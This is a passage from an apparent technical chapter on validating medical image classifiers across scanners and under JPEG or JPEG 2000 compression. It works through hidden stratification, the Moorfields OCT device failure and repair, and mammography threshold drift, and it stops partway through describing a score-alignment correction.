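# Testing clinical image classifiers by acquisition device and under image compression

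## How a medical image is made, stored and classified

A clinical image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Developers usually summarize its accuracy in one figure computed over a large set of test images. That figure can be high even if the classifier fails on images from one scanner, or on images that lost detail to file compression, because those images may be only a small part of the test set.

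Two kinds of test can expose such failures. In device-stratified validation, the evaluator reports accuracy separately for each scanner or camera. In compression-robustness testing, the evaluator compresses the same images with increasing loss and records how the predictions change. Both depend on what happens to an image before it reaches the classifier.

### From sensor to score

In a diabetes screening clinic, a retinal camera sends a flash through the pupil, and its lenses focus the returning light on a sensor. The lenses, flash and sensor together determine the photograph's field of view, sharpness, colour balance and noise, so differences between devices affect the image from capture onward. Radiography uses an X-ray detector instead, and detectors also differ in resolution and noise.

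The manufacturer's software then turns the sensor readings into a picture. It balances the colours, stretches the contrast, suppresses noise and sharpens edges to suit a human reader. Because of this processing, two cameras with identical sensors can produce different-looking images, and so can one camera before and after a software update. "Acquisition device" therefore means here the combination of manufacturer, model, individual unit and processing software.

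Next, the camera or its workstation writes a file. Most hospitals use DICOM, a standard format that stores the pixels with a header naming the device and its settings. The pixels may be uncompressed, compressed losslessly (the decoder recovers every value exactly), or compressed lossily (some information is permanently lost). A gateway or export tool can also compress the pixels when it re-encodes the file on its way to an archive, a risk that matters most for pathology slides. Export tools sometimes strip the header too, which removes the record of which device made the image.

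Before classification, software crops the image and shrinks it to the size the network expects. A photograph 3,000 pixels wide might shrink to 500, so that each new pixel averages 36 old ones. This removes some compression damage, so a classifier working on shrunken images may tolerate compression that would make one working at full resolution less accurate. It also removes some small lesions. The network then converts the pixels into a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the clinic refers patients who score above a threshold to a specialist.

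Yang, Amer and Jiang (2021) point out in *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification* that a network's input is seldom raw data, though researchers often call it that. Most pictures in ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs on which many networks first train, are already high-quality JPEG files. The "original" in a compression experiment may also be a compressed file.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) treat an image $X$ as an imperfect measurement of the patient's real anatomy $Z$, which nobody observes directly. The relation between them, $P(X \mid Z)$, depends on the scanner, the resolution, the contrast and the imaging protocol. An acquisition shift is a change in $P(X \mid Z)$ between the training images and the images on which the classifier later runs, so that the same anatomy would give a different image. Castro and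 colleagues distinguish this from a population shift, in which the anatomy itself differs, for example because the patients are older, and from a prevalence shift, in which the disease is more or less common.

In real hospitals, these shifts tend to occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed using a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and mostly younger patients, then deployed in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Image quality and patient age change at once. A network trained on data in which the two are correlated may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. Image quality is then a confounder, a variable linked to both the picture and the diagnosis. A team that discards noisy or low-contrast scans for quality control while assembling a dataset also creates an acquisition shift between that dataset and the clinic.

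The usual countermeasures are to resample all images to a common resolution and normalise their brightness, but these are only partly effective. *Beyond high hopes*, a review of the 2019–2021 literature on machine learning in medical imaging, lists high image variation among the field's recurring difficulties and attributes it to unstandardised acquisition, reconstruction and preprocessing protocols.

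### Counts, scores and thresholds

The basic accuracy measures all come from counting. Suppose 1,000 patients have their retinas photographed, 900 on device A and 100 on device B, and that 100 of them have the disease. At the clinic's threshold an imaginary classifier gives these results:

| | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 85 | 5 | 72 | 738 |
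| Device B | 5 | 5 | 18 | 72 |
| Both devices | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 |

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 patients with a disease and 900 without it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears (810 of 900, also 90%). A doctor looking at a flagged patient cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In this example it is only 50% (90 of 180), because healthy patients far outnumber diseased ones. Positive predictive value therefore changes with the prevalence of the disease, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

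All these figures belong to one operating point, meaning one threshold with the sensitivity and specificity it gives. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

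AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, so it does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. If all the images from one device score 0.1 too high, the AUC on that device stays the same, but a clinic using a fixed threshold refers many more healthy people. Some mammography scanners cause this kind of problem.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies: among patients who score about 0.2, about one in five has the disease. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every score would ruin a classifier's calibration without changing its AUC.

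Every such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the true value. For the overall sensitivity of 90 out of 100, the widely used Wilson formula gives an interval of roughly 83% to 94%. Device B's sensitivity of 5 out of 10 has a very wide interval, from 24% to 76%, but it still suggests a real problem because it lies entirely below device A's interval of 88% to 98%.

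### Weighted averages and hidden stratification

The overall sensitivity in the table is the average of the two devices' sensitivities, weighted by the number of diseased patients imaged on each. Device A imaged 90% of them, so the overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% = 90%. If the classifier had missed every diseased patient on device B, the overall sensitivity would still have been 85%. The images from each device form a stratum, which is a part of the test set that shares one property, and the largest stratum mostly determines the overall figure.

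AUC gives a rare device even less weight, because it is computed over pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 such pairs. Both patients come from device A in 81% of the pairs, from different devices in 18%, and from device B in only 1%. The classifier's ability to separate diseased from healthy patients on device B therefore contributes only one hundredth of the pooled AUC. If device B raises or lowers all its scores, the mixed pairs can also change the pooled AUC, even though the ranking within each device stays the same.

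In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "hidden stratification", meaning that a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases. These subsets may affect a model's training, its measured performance and, most importantly, the clinical outcomes of using it. The paper starts from the observation that medical labels are coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. If a test set records only "cancer", its results cannot show that a classifier keeps missing one type.

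One of their examples was a network that detects hip fractures on pelvic radiographs, with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist labelled the 643 fractures in more detail, and the overall sensitivity of 0.981 came apart:

| Fracture site | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.997 |
| Subcapital | 169 | 0.987 |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.911 |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.957 |

The weighted average of these four rows is again 0.981, and the two most common sites account for over four fifths of the weight. Cervical fractures make up about 14% of the cases in the table but, by the same calculation, about 60% of the misses. The subsets differed significantly from the overall results in sensitivity at the relevant operating point, but not in AUC. An evaluator who compared only the AUCs of the subsets could have missed the problem.

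The more alarming example concerns pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In the public chest radiograph collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The network reached an AUC of 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The untreated patients are the ones in danger, and the headline AUC of 0.87 gave little hint of how poorly the network did on them. (The headline is not an 80/20 average of the other two, which would come to 0.91, so the three figures presumably rest on somewhat different comparison groups. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large enough to survive that uncertainty.)

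Rarity is only one cause of poor performance on a stratum. The paper also suggests poor labels, subtle visual features and misleading cues such as the drain. In a set of limb radiographs, metal implants were the rarest of the labelled abnormalities and the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.98, while degenerative joint disease was the most common and had an AUC of 0.76. Still, rarity in the training data can lower accuracy. In an experiment with everyday pictures, the team removed three quarters of the training images of dolphins, and accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4. Accuracy could fall in the same way on images from a scanner that contributed little training data.

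Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find a stratum that nobody has labelled. In the first, experts list the important strata in advance and label the test set accordingly, which is thorough but expensive and misses any strata they didn't think of. In the second, experts look for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. The third uses a clustering algorithm to group the images by the network's internal features, then compares error rates between groups. Clustering worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, but it failed to separate the important strata in the limb radiographs.

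Subgroups defined by acquisition device are easier to identify than most, because the DICOM header usually names the device and no expert has to label anything. They stay hidden only when nobody looks for them or the header is missing. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists scanning equipment among the subsets that need separate evaluation, and requires test datasets to keep the metadata that identify those subsets. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, calls for sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals for each subgroup, including subgroups defined by scanner.

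A poor result on one device does not by itself prove that the device is the cause, because subgroups can overlap. An older scanner, for example, may be in the hospital with the sicker patients. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, makes this point about race, age, breast density and imaging findings, which earlier work had mostly treated as independent. After adjustment for these overlaps, missed abnormalities were still more common where the breast tissue showed architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern without a clear mass), but they were not significantly associated with tissue density or race.

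### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG is the most common lossy image format. The standards body CCITT (1992) published its specification jointly with ISO. JPEG compresses images in stages, exploiting the weaknesses of human eyesight.

A colour image usually starts as red, green and blue values. The encoder converts these into one brightness value (luma) and two colour-difference values (chroma) per pixel. People see fine detail mainly in brightness, so many encoders then apply chroma subsampling, which keeps the brightness of every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each group of two or four pixels. With groups of four, this step alone halves the data. It doesn't apply to greyscale radiographs, but it does apply to retinal photographs and stained pathology slides, where colour carries diagnostic information.

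The encoder next cuts each component into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and treats every block separately. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values $f(x,y)$ as 64 coefficients $F(u,v)$:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $C(0)=1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C$ is 1 otherwise. Each coefficient measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block. $F(0,0)$ is proportional to the block's average brightness, low values of $u$ and $v$ correspond to gentle gradients, and high values correspond to fine stripes and checks. The encoder has discarded nothing so far, so an inverse transform would restore the block apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

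The main loss occurs during quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number, which the decoder later multiplies by the same step. For example, if a coefficient is 37 and its step is 10, the encoder rounds 3.7 to 4 and the decoder restores 40, an error of 3. If a coefficient is 6 and its step is 24, the encoder rounds 0.25 to 0, the decoder restores 0, and the detail is lost. The error can reach half the step, so with a step of 24 every coefficient smaller than 12 in magnitude becomes 0.

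Both steps appear in the example brightness table that CCITT printed with the standard. The table's steps are based on experiments on what people can see, and range from 10 for some of the broadest patterns to 121 for some of the finest. The standard prescribes no default table, and camera makers and programmers may supply their own. After quantisation, most of the fine-pattern coefficients are zero. The encoder reads the block in a zigzag from coarse patterns to fine ones, which gathers the zeros into long runs, and then compresses the result without further loss.

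This procedure rounds neighbouring blocks separately, so at strong compression their edges stop matching and a grid of squares appears. It also blurs sharp edges and adds faint ripples around them. Weak fine texture disappears first, because its coefficients are small and its rounding steps are large. Losing that texture is a reasonable trade for a smaller file in holiday photographs, but less clearly so in medical images, where faint texture may be a sign of disease. Lane (1999) warned in *JPEG image compression FAQ, part 1/2* that errors invisible to the eye could matter to anyone planning to analyse images by machine.

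### JPEG 2000

JPEG 2000, a later standard from the same committee, replaces the cosine transform with a wavelet transform. The encoder splits the image into a half-size version and the details needed to rebuild the full size, which are horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. It then splits the half-size version the same way, and repeats this several times. The encoder quantises and codes the details at each scale, and can stop when the file reaches a chosen size.

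JPEG 2000 applies its transform to the whole image, or to large tiles of it, so strong compression produces blur and ripples around edges rather than an 8 by 8 grid. It can also keep the full range of shades in a radiograph, which commonly has 10 to 16 bits per value. Baseline JPEG stores only 8 bits, or 256 shades of grey, so thousands of shades must be reduced to 256 before quantisation loses further information. JPEG 2000 also has a lossless mode.

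The two formats therefore damage images differently, so a classifier that tolerates one at a given file size may not tolerate the other.

### Quality factors, compression ratios and similarity measures

A JPEG user normally sets a quality factor between 1 and 100, which scales the quantisation table. In the Independent JPEG Group's widely used software, a quality of 50 uses the standard's example table unchanged, 75 halves the steps, and 25 doubles them. At 90, the step of 24 shrinks to 5, and the coefficient of 6 that was rounded to zero in the worked example is reconstructed as 5. CCITT notes that halving the example steps usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the source. This agrees with Lane's advice that 75 is about the lowest setting at which a typical image shows no defects.

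The JPEG quality number is not a percentage, and it means little without the name of the program because programs use different scales. Lane reported that a setting of 50 in Apple's software of the time matched about 80 on the Independent JPEG Group's scale, and that Paint Shop Pro's scale was reversed, with lower numbers giving higher quality. Photoshop's later scale had a top setting of 12, which corresponds to about 98 in the image editor GIMP, according to *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007). Two files with equivalent quantisation can still differ in colour detail because programs handle chroma subsampling differently. Some offer it as a separate setting, whereas Photoshop turns it off automatically at high quality.

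The compression ratio is the uncompressed size divided by the compressed size. It depends on both the quality factor, which sets how coarsely the encoder rounds, and the amount of detail in the image. At the same quality factor, a mammogram with a wide black background shrinks far more than a slide crowded with cell nuclei, and a noisy detector produces larger files than a less noisy one. Because the ratio varies across a dataset compressed at one quality factor, compressing every image to the same ratio requires different quality factors.

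Compression ratios are also misleading when comparing colour with greyscale images. By Lane's estimates, colour images can often be compressed by 10:1 to 20:1 without visible loss, while the limit for greyscale is often near 5:1. Most of this gap comes from the difference in uncompressed size. A colour image of one million pixels occupies 3 megabytes uncompressed and 200 kilobytes at 15:1. A greyscale JPEG of similar visual quality is only 10% to 25% smaller, say 160 kilobytes, but its uncompressed size was 1 megabyte, so its ratio is about 6:1. Evidence that 15:1 is safe for retinal photographs is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe for chest radiographs.

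Since neither number measures the damage to a particular image, researchers often add a similarity measure. The simplest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. One takes the difference between the original and the compressed image at every pixel, squares the differences, and averages them to obtain the mean squared error (MSE). For 8-bit images, in decibels,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

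Higher PSNR means closer agreement, and 40 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. PSNR does not depend on where the errors fall. In an image of one million pixels, changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 50 grey levels is enough to erase a small lesion, yet PSNR is 48 decibels, an excellent value. Brightening the whole original image evenly by 5 grey levels instead gives a PSNR of only 34 decibels, although every detail is still there.

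SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes closer to human judgement. It compares two images, $a$ and $b$, in small windows, and in each window it combines the agreement of average brightness ($\mu$), of contrast ($\sigma$) and of pattern (the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$):

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ only prevent division by very small numbers, and identical images score 1. SSIM falls slightly when brightness changes evenly and sharply when structure is lost. But researchers usually average it over all windows, so a lesion ruined in a few windows barely changes the average, much as with PSNR. Both measures also need a pixel-aligned original, so they suit compression experiments better than comparisons between two cameras.

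Neither measure involves the classifier, which can do better on a heavily compressed image than on the original. Yang and colleagues compressed ImageNet photographs at ten quality factors from 100 down to 10. Average accuracy fell with the quality factor, as expected, but single images often did not follow this trend. For one photograph, the network gave the correct label a probability of 37% on the original and ranked it second. At quality 10, where the image was visibly poor, the probability rose to 72% and the label ranked first. When the researchers used the correct labels to pick the best version of each photograph, accuracy rose by 5.6% on average over two networks. A network that took in all the versions at once, without being given the correct labels, gained only about 0.4%.

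Yang and colleagues think this probably happened because coarse quantisation removed distracting background and left the main object standing out. There is less reason to expect such a benefit in medical images, where the classifier may need the faint detail. The finding matters more for evaluation, because if compression corrects some predictions and makes others wrong, average accuracy can hold steady while many individual patients receive a different answer. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare each image's score before and after compression.

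## Retinal scans from an unseen device at Moorfields Eye Hospital

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that recommended how urgently a patient needed to see a retina specialist. It matched the best specialists in the study on scans from one manufacturer's machine, but was wrong for nearly half the patients on scans from another's. The researchers then fixed the system with fairly little new data.

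The scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which works somewhat like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light. It builds a three-dimensional image from a stack of cross-sections, with a resolution of about 5 thousandths of a millimetre, fine enough to show the layers of the retina and any fluid between them. Moorfields routinely scanned these patients with the Topcon 3D OCT-2000, and the second most used machine was the Heidelberg Spectralis.

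### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

DeepMind used two networks, whereas many classifiers go from pixels to a score in one. A tissue network labels every voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of the scan with one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease such as fluid within the retina, and artefacts such as blinks. Ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand in 877 Topcon scans to train it. They outlined only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which let them cover more patients with the same effort.

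A referral network then takes the finished map as input, rather than the scan, and recommends one of four actions: urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The team trained it on the maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, labelled with diagnoses and referral decisions. To make the results more stable, they trained five copies of each network and averaged the 25 resulting predictions for every scan.

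The reason for this split, in the terms of Castro and colleagues, is that the tissue map estimates the patient's real anatomy. A new scanner changes how the anatomy looks, so the tissue network has to learn the new appearance. Fluid under the retina calls for the same referral whichever machine recorded it, so in principle the referral network can stay as it is.

### Results on three manufacturers' machines

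De Fauw and colleagues judged each recommendation against the correct referral, which they determined afterwards from the patient's full clinical records. The table shows the results before and after retraining, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Test scans | Training scans for the tissue network | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 Topcon | 55 of 997 | 5.5% | 4% to 7% |
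| Spectralis | 877 Topcon | 54 of 116 | 46.6% | 38% to 56% |
| Spectralis | 877 Topcon, 152 Spectralis | 4 of 116 | 3.4% | 1% to 9% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 877 Topcon | 10 of 61 | 16.4% | 9% to 28% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | Retrained with 6 Zeiss scans | 6 of 61 | 9.8% | 5% to 20% |

On the Topcon scans, the two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they, like the system, saw only the scan. On the Spectralis scans, the unmodified system was too inaccurate for clinical use, though it still did better than calling every patient "routine", which would have been wrong 70% of the time.

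The Spectralis images had higher contrast than the Topcon ones and showed the choroid, the layer of blood vessels beneath the retina, more clearly. The tissue network's training data contained no images with this appearance, and the network labelled the newly visible structures as additional retinal layers. It had to give every voxel one of 15 labels, none of which meant "unfamiliar". The referral network therefore received an incorrect tissue map. A quality check that rejects blurred or dim scans would not have caught this, because the scans were sharper than usual.

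Before retraining, the five copies of the tissue network produced strongly different maps of the same Spectralis scan; after retraining, the maps agreed on most structures. This warning sign could be detected without any diagnoses. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could serve as an automatic quality check, but they did not test it as one. Copies trained on the same scans could also produce the same wrong map.

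The Zeiss result comes from a feasibility study on the few Zeiss scans the hospital had. It suggests that the drop in performance depends on how much the new images differ from the training images, so success on one unseen device may not carry over to another. After retraining with six extra scans, the system made four fewer errors in 61 scans, which is too small a difference to show how much the extra scans helped.

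### What an average would have hidden

If the team had pooled both large test sets before the repair and published a single figure, it would have reported 109 errors in 1,113 patients, an error rate of 9.8%. The system performed very well on the Topcon and very badly on the Spectralis, but the pooled figure would have made it look mediocre. Spectralis patients made up a tenth of the pooled set and accounted for half of the errors.

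A smaller share of Spectralis scans would have hidden the failure better. If $w$ is the fraction of scans from the Spectralis,

$$\text{average error}=(1-w)\times 5.5\%+w\times 46.6\%$$

If Spectralis scans made up 5% of the total, the average error rate would be about 7.6%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 would have had a Spectralis scan, and about 23 of those would have received the wrong recommendation. The overall rate would still have seemed respectable, since six of the eight human experts in the study had error rates above 7.3% when they read the scans alone. With a 3% share, the average falls to 6.7%, which equals the best specialist's rate and is within the range of chance variation around the Topcon result. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would then have had no reason to suspect a problem.

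The 5.5% is itself an average. The study used 28 Topcon machines and 9 Spectralis machines across the hospital's sites, but De Fauw and colleagues give only one error rate per device model, so a single badly adjusted Topcon could go unnoticed.

### The repair and what it proved

To fix the system, the team had ophthalmologists outline tissues in 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. They retrained the tissue network on these scans and the original 877 Topcon scans. They also gave it a few separate layers for each device, which convert that device's images into a common form before the shared layers process them. The Spectralis records 49 slices per scan and the Topcon records 128, so they removed slices from the Topcon scans to match. They did not change the referral network or train it on new diagnoses.

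The repair cut errors on the 116 Spectralis patients from 54 to 4. Because the patients, scans and referral network stayed the same, the appearance of the images must have caused most of the errors, rather than any greater difficulty in assessing these patients. Their mix of cases did differ a little from the Topcon set, with 16% needing only observation, against 25%.

A sample of 116 patients is too small to show whether the repaired system is as accurate on the Spectralis as on the Topcon. The interval around the Spectralis error rate of 3.4% runs from roughly 1% to 9%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the Topcon's 5.5%. De Fauw and colleagues describe the result as "the same performance" because they found no significant difference, but failing to find a difference in a small sample does not establish equality. By their own calculation, the probability that the true error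 rate is lower on the Spectralis than on the Topcon is 0.774, which leaves about a 23% chance that it is higher. The chapter on design discusses how many patients would be enough.

Only 34 of the 116 patients needed urgent referral, the group in which errors matter most. Even if the system had caught all 34, the 95% confidence interval would still have included a miss rate of one in ten. More reassuringly, five retina specialists who had the clinical notes as well as the scans made between 2 and 4 errors on the same 116 patients, so the system's 4 errors were within the human range.

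The repair needed few labelled scans, though more than the headline figure of 152 suggests. Ophthalmologists outlined tissues in a further 112 Spectralis scans, which the team used to choose the network's settings. The total of 264 is still far fewer than the 14,884 scans used to train the referral network.

The team also trained a conventional single network to go straight from Topcon scans to referrals. Its error rate on the Topcon was also 5.5%, but they give no result for it on the Spectralis. It might have failed less badly than the two-stage system, or a few hundred diagnosed Spectralis scans might have been enough to fix it. The study therefore shows that a tissue map makes repair possible with few labels, but not that it makes repair easier than it would be without one.

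### How far the remedy carries over

A tissue map helps only if it contains what the diagnosis depends on. The Moorfields map puts all the healthy layers of the retina in one class, so it cannot show that one layer has thinned while another has swollen. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the map might need extra labels or measurements for the nerve fibre layer, which matters in glaucoma, and for methods that diagnose from fine image texture. Each addition brings back some dependence on the device, because fine texture differs between scanners.

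The tissue network also has to be repaired again for each new machine, and recent work has not removed that need. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) presents a method designed to separate a device's visual style from the anatomy. Trained only on Spectralis data and tested on other manufacturers' scans, it outlined lesions with a Dice score of 0.45, where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline and 0 means none. Competing methods did worse, and the paper calls the problem unsolved. *AA-OCTSeg* (2026) still lists transfer between devices among the main difficulties in outlining retinal layers. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (Chutani and Yalavarthy, 2026) attributes losses of accuracy on new scanners partly to speckle, the grainy noise in every OCT image, which varies between devices.

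Another remedy needs neither the map nor new labels. Tu, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested it in *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, using scans of the fovea, the centre of the retina, which does not develop fully in some children. They first trained a standard network, ResNet50, on scans from one OCT machine and applied it directly to scans from another, where it flagged 95% of the normal scans as abnormal. ResNet50 is an old design, so this result does not show that every current model would fail as badly.

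In the same experiment, the failed network had a misleadingly high F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignores the healthy patients whom a classifier correctly clears. About three quarters of the test scans were abnormal, judging by the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Tu and colleagues report for what appears to be the same test set, so a program that called every scan abnormal would also have an F1 score of 0.86.

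To solve this, the team trained the network on labelled scans from the old machine and unlabelled scans from the new one. One part of the network learns to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. Another part predicts which machine each scan came from, and training adjusts the shared image features so that this prediction fails. Ideally, the remaining features carry information about the disease but not the device. False alarms on the new machine fell from 95% to 11% of normal scans (the team's table gives 7% for the same pair of machines), and sensitivity was 98%.

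Models that worked well on one new machine did not always work well on another. Tu and colleagues built six such models and tested them on 242 scans from a Heidelberg Spectralis, which was not used in training. Four had AUCs between 0.954 and 0.976, but the other two had AUCs of only 0.871 and 0.793. The model with the AUC of 0.793 had been 97% accurate on the machine it was adapted for. Patients' average age was 12 on the handheld device and 56 on one of the table-mounted ones, so these gaps reflect differences in population as well as in equipment.

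Researchers at Moorfields now test for the problem in advance. Jeffry Hogg, a lead researcher on a later study of AI for wet macular degeneration, explained in The Ophthalmologist's *Optimizing nAMD Treatment with AI* (2026) that the team included both Topcon and Heidelberg scans for this reason, and saw no loss of accuracy on either. The Topcon scans were DICOM files and the Heidelberg scans were TIFF files, so if accuracy had dropped on one of them, the comparison could not have shown whether the scanner or the file format caused the drop.

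Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, tested the DeepMind system on scans from British optometry practices. The system supported machines from only two manufacturers, and 30% of the images from those machines had an unsuitable size or format. It could process scans from 204 of the 396 participants.

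For those 204, its sensitivity for any referral was 96% and its specificity was only 20%. The interval around the specificity is wide (8% to 37%) because few participants needed no referral. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025), by the same team, points to the gap between the system's fixed referral rules and the judgement of clinicians, who also knew the patient's history. Every referral the system recommended was correct by its own rules, so scanner differences are probably not the main reason for the false alarms.

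The 96% sensitivity excludes the 192 participants whose scans the system could not read. If these participants needed referral as often as the others did, the system identified only about half of all participants who needed it.

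## Mammography scanners that shift the decision threshold

The Moorfields system failed on the Spectralis because it misread the tissue. A new scanner can also shift every score, which leaves the AUC unchanged but changes the decisions made at a fixed threshold. The clearest evidence comes from breast screening, where women without symptoms have mammograms on X-ray machines from several manufacturers. The programme calls back the few women whose images look suspicious, and the share it calls back is the recall rate.

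### A scanner that adds one to every score

Suppose that a classifier's scores on scanner A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 in healthy women and mean 2 in women with cancer, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.84. The difference between a random cancer score and a random healthy score has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

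$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scanner B produces images that add 1 to every score, and the threshold remains at 1.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Scanner B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Equal shares, pooled | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

If 10 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the classifier finds one or two more cancers per 1,000 women with scanner B than with scanner A, but raises about 495 false alarms instead of 157. A scanner that subtracted 1 from each score would be more dangerous, because half the cancers would go unflagged and the clinic would notice only a drop in recalls, which it would welcome.

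The pooled AUC is lower than either scanner's own because half of the pairs mix scanners. A woman with cancer on scanner A outscores a healthy woman on scanner B only 76% of the time, while a woman with cancer on scanner B outscores a healthy woman on scanner A 98% of the time. Averaging these with the two same-scanner pairings gives 0.90. An evaluator could easily dismiss a fall from 0.92 to 0.90.

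Pooling test sets can also raise the AUC above its value on each set. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) reports a model with an AUC of 0.945 on American and British examinations together, but 0.838 on the American ones alone and 0.892 on the British. Cancer was far more common in the British set (31% against 0.9%), and the model gave British images higher scores. The next section covers the same problem when the scanner is linked to the diagnosis.

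### One threshold on four manufacturers' machines

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on real mammograms. They trained a ResNet-50 on 12,285 cases from OPTIMAM, a British mammography database. The training set was enriched with cancers, so 22.7% of its images were positive. They then used a reference set from Hologic machines to set the threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity. Finally, they tested the classifier on images from three makes of scanner that were not in its training data.

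| Scanner | Country | Cases | Positive images | Youden's index before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (reference) | UK | 3,221 | 2.5% | | |
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On the Giotto, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.295, so at least one of them was below 0.65. If the scores followed bell curves like those in the worked example, one would have been about 0.99 and the other about 0.30. The AUC nevertheless stayed high on all three makes of scanner.

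Roschewitz and colleagues found that the balance between sensitivity and specificity also changed substantially on the Siemens and GE machines, even though Youden's index barely moved. The worked example shows how this can happen. A scanner that adds 0.3 to every score raises sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.90 and lowers specificity from 0.84 to 0.76, so the index falls only from 0.68 to 0.66. A scanner that subtracts 0.3 has the same index, but its sensitivity is 0.76 and its specificity is 0.90. The first scanner gives false alarms to about a quarter of healthy women and the second misses about a quarter of cancers, so a nearly unchanged index does not mean that a scanner needs no correction.

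The index changes so little here because the original threshold already maximised it. Near that maximum, a small shift in the threshold raises either sensitivity or specificity by about as much as it lowers the other. The index also weights the two equally, though few screening programmes would. An evaluator therefore has to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each device.

The Giotto result may not be due to the scanner alone, because all the Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK, so the women and the screening practice differed too. The Siemens and GE comparisons used only UK images, and the shifts there were smaller.

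### Aligning scores without diagnoses

The correction in the table is Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It needs scores from the new scanner but no diagnoses, which in screening may take months or years to arrive. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on a reference set from the old scanner and an alignment set from the new one. For each set, compute the cumulative distribution, $F_{\text{ref}}$ or $F_{\text{new}}$, which gives the fraction of scores at or below any value.
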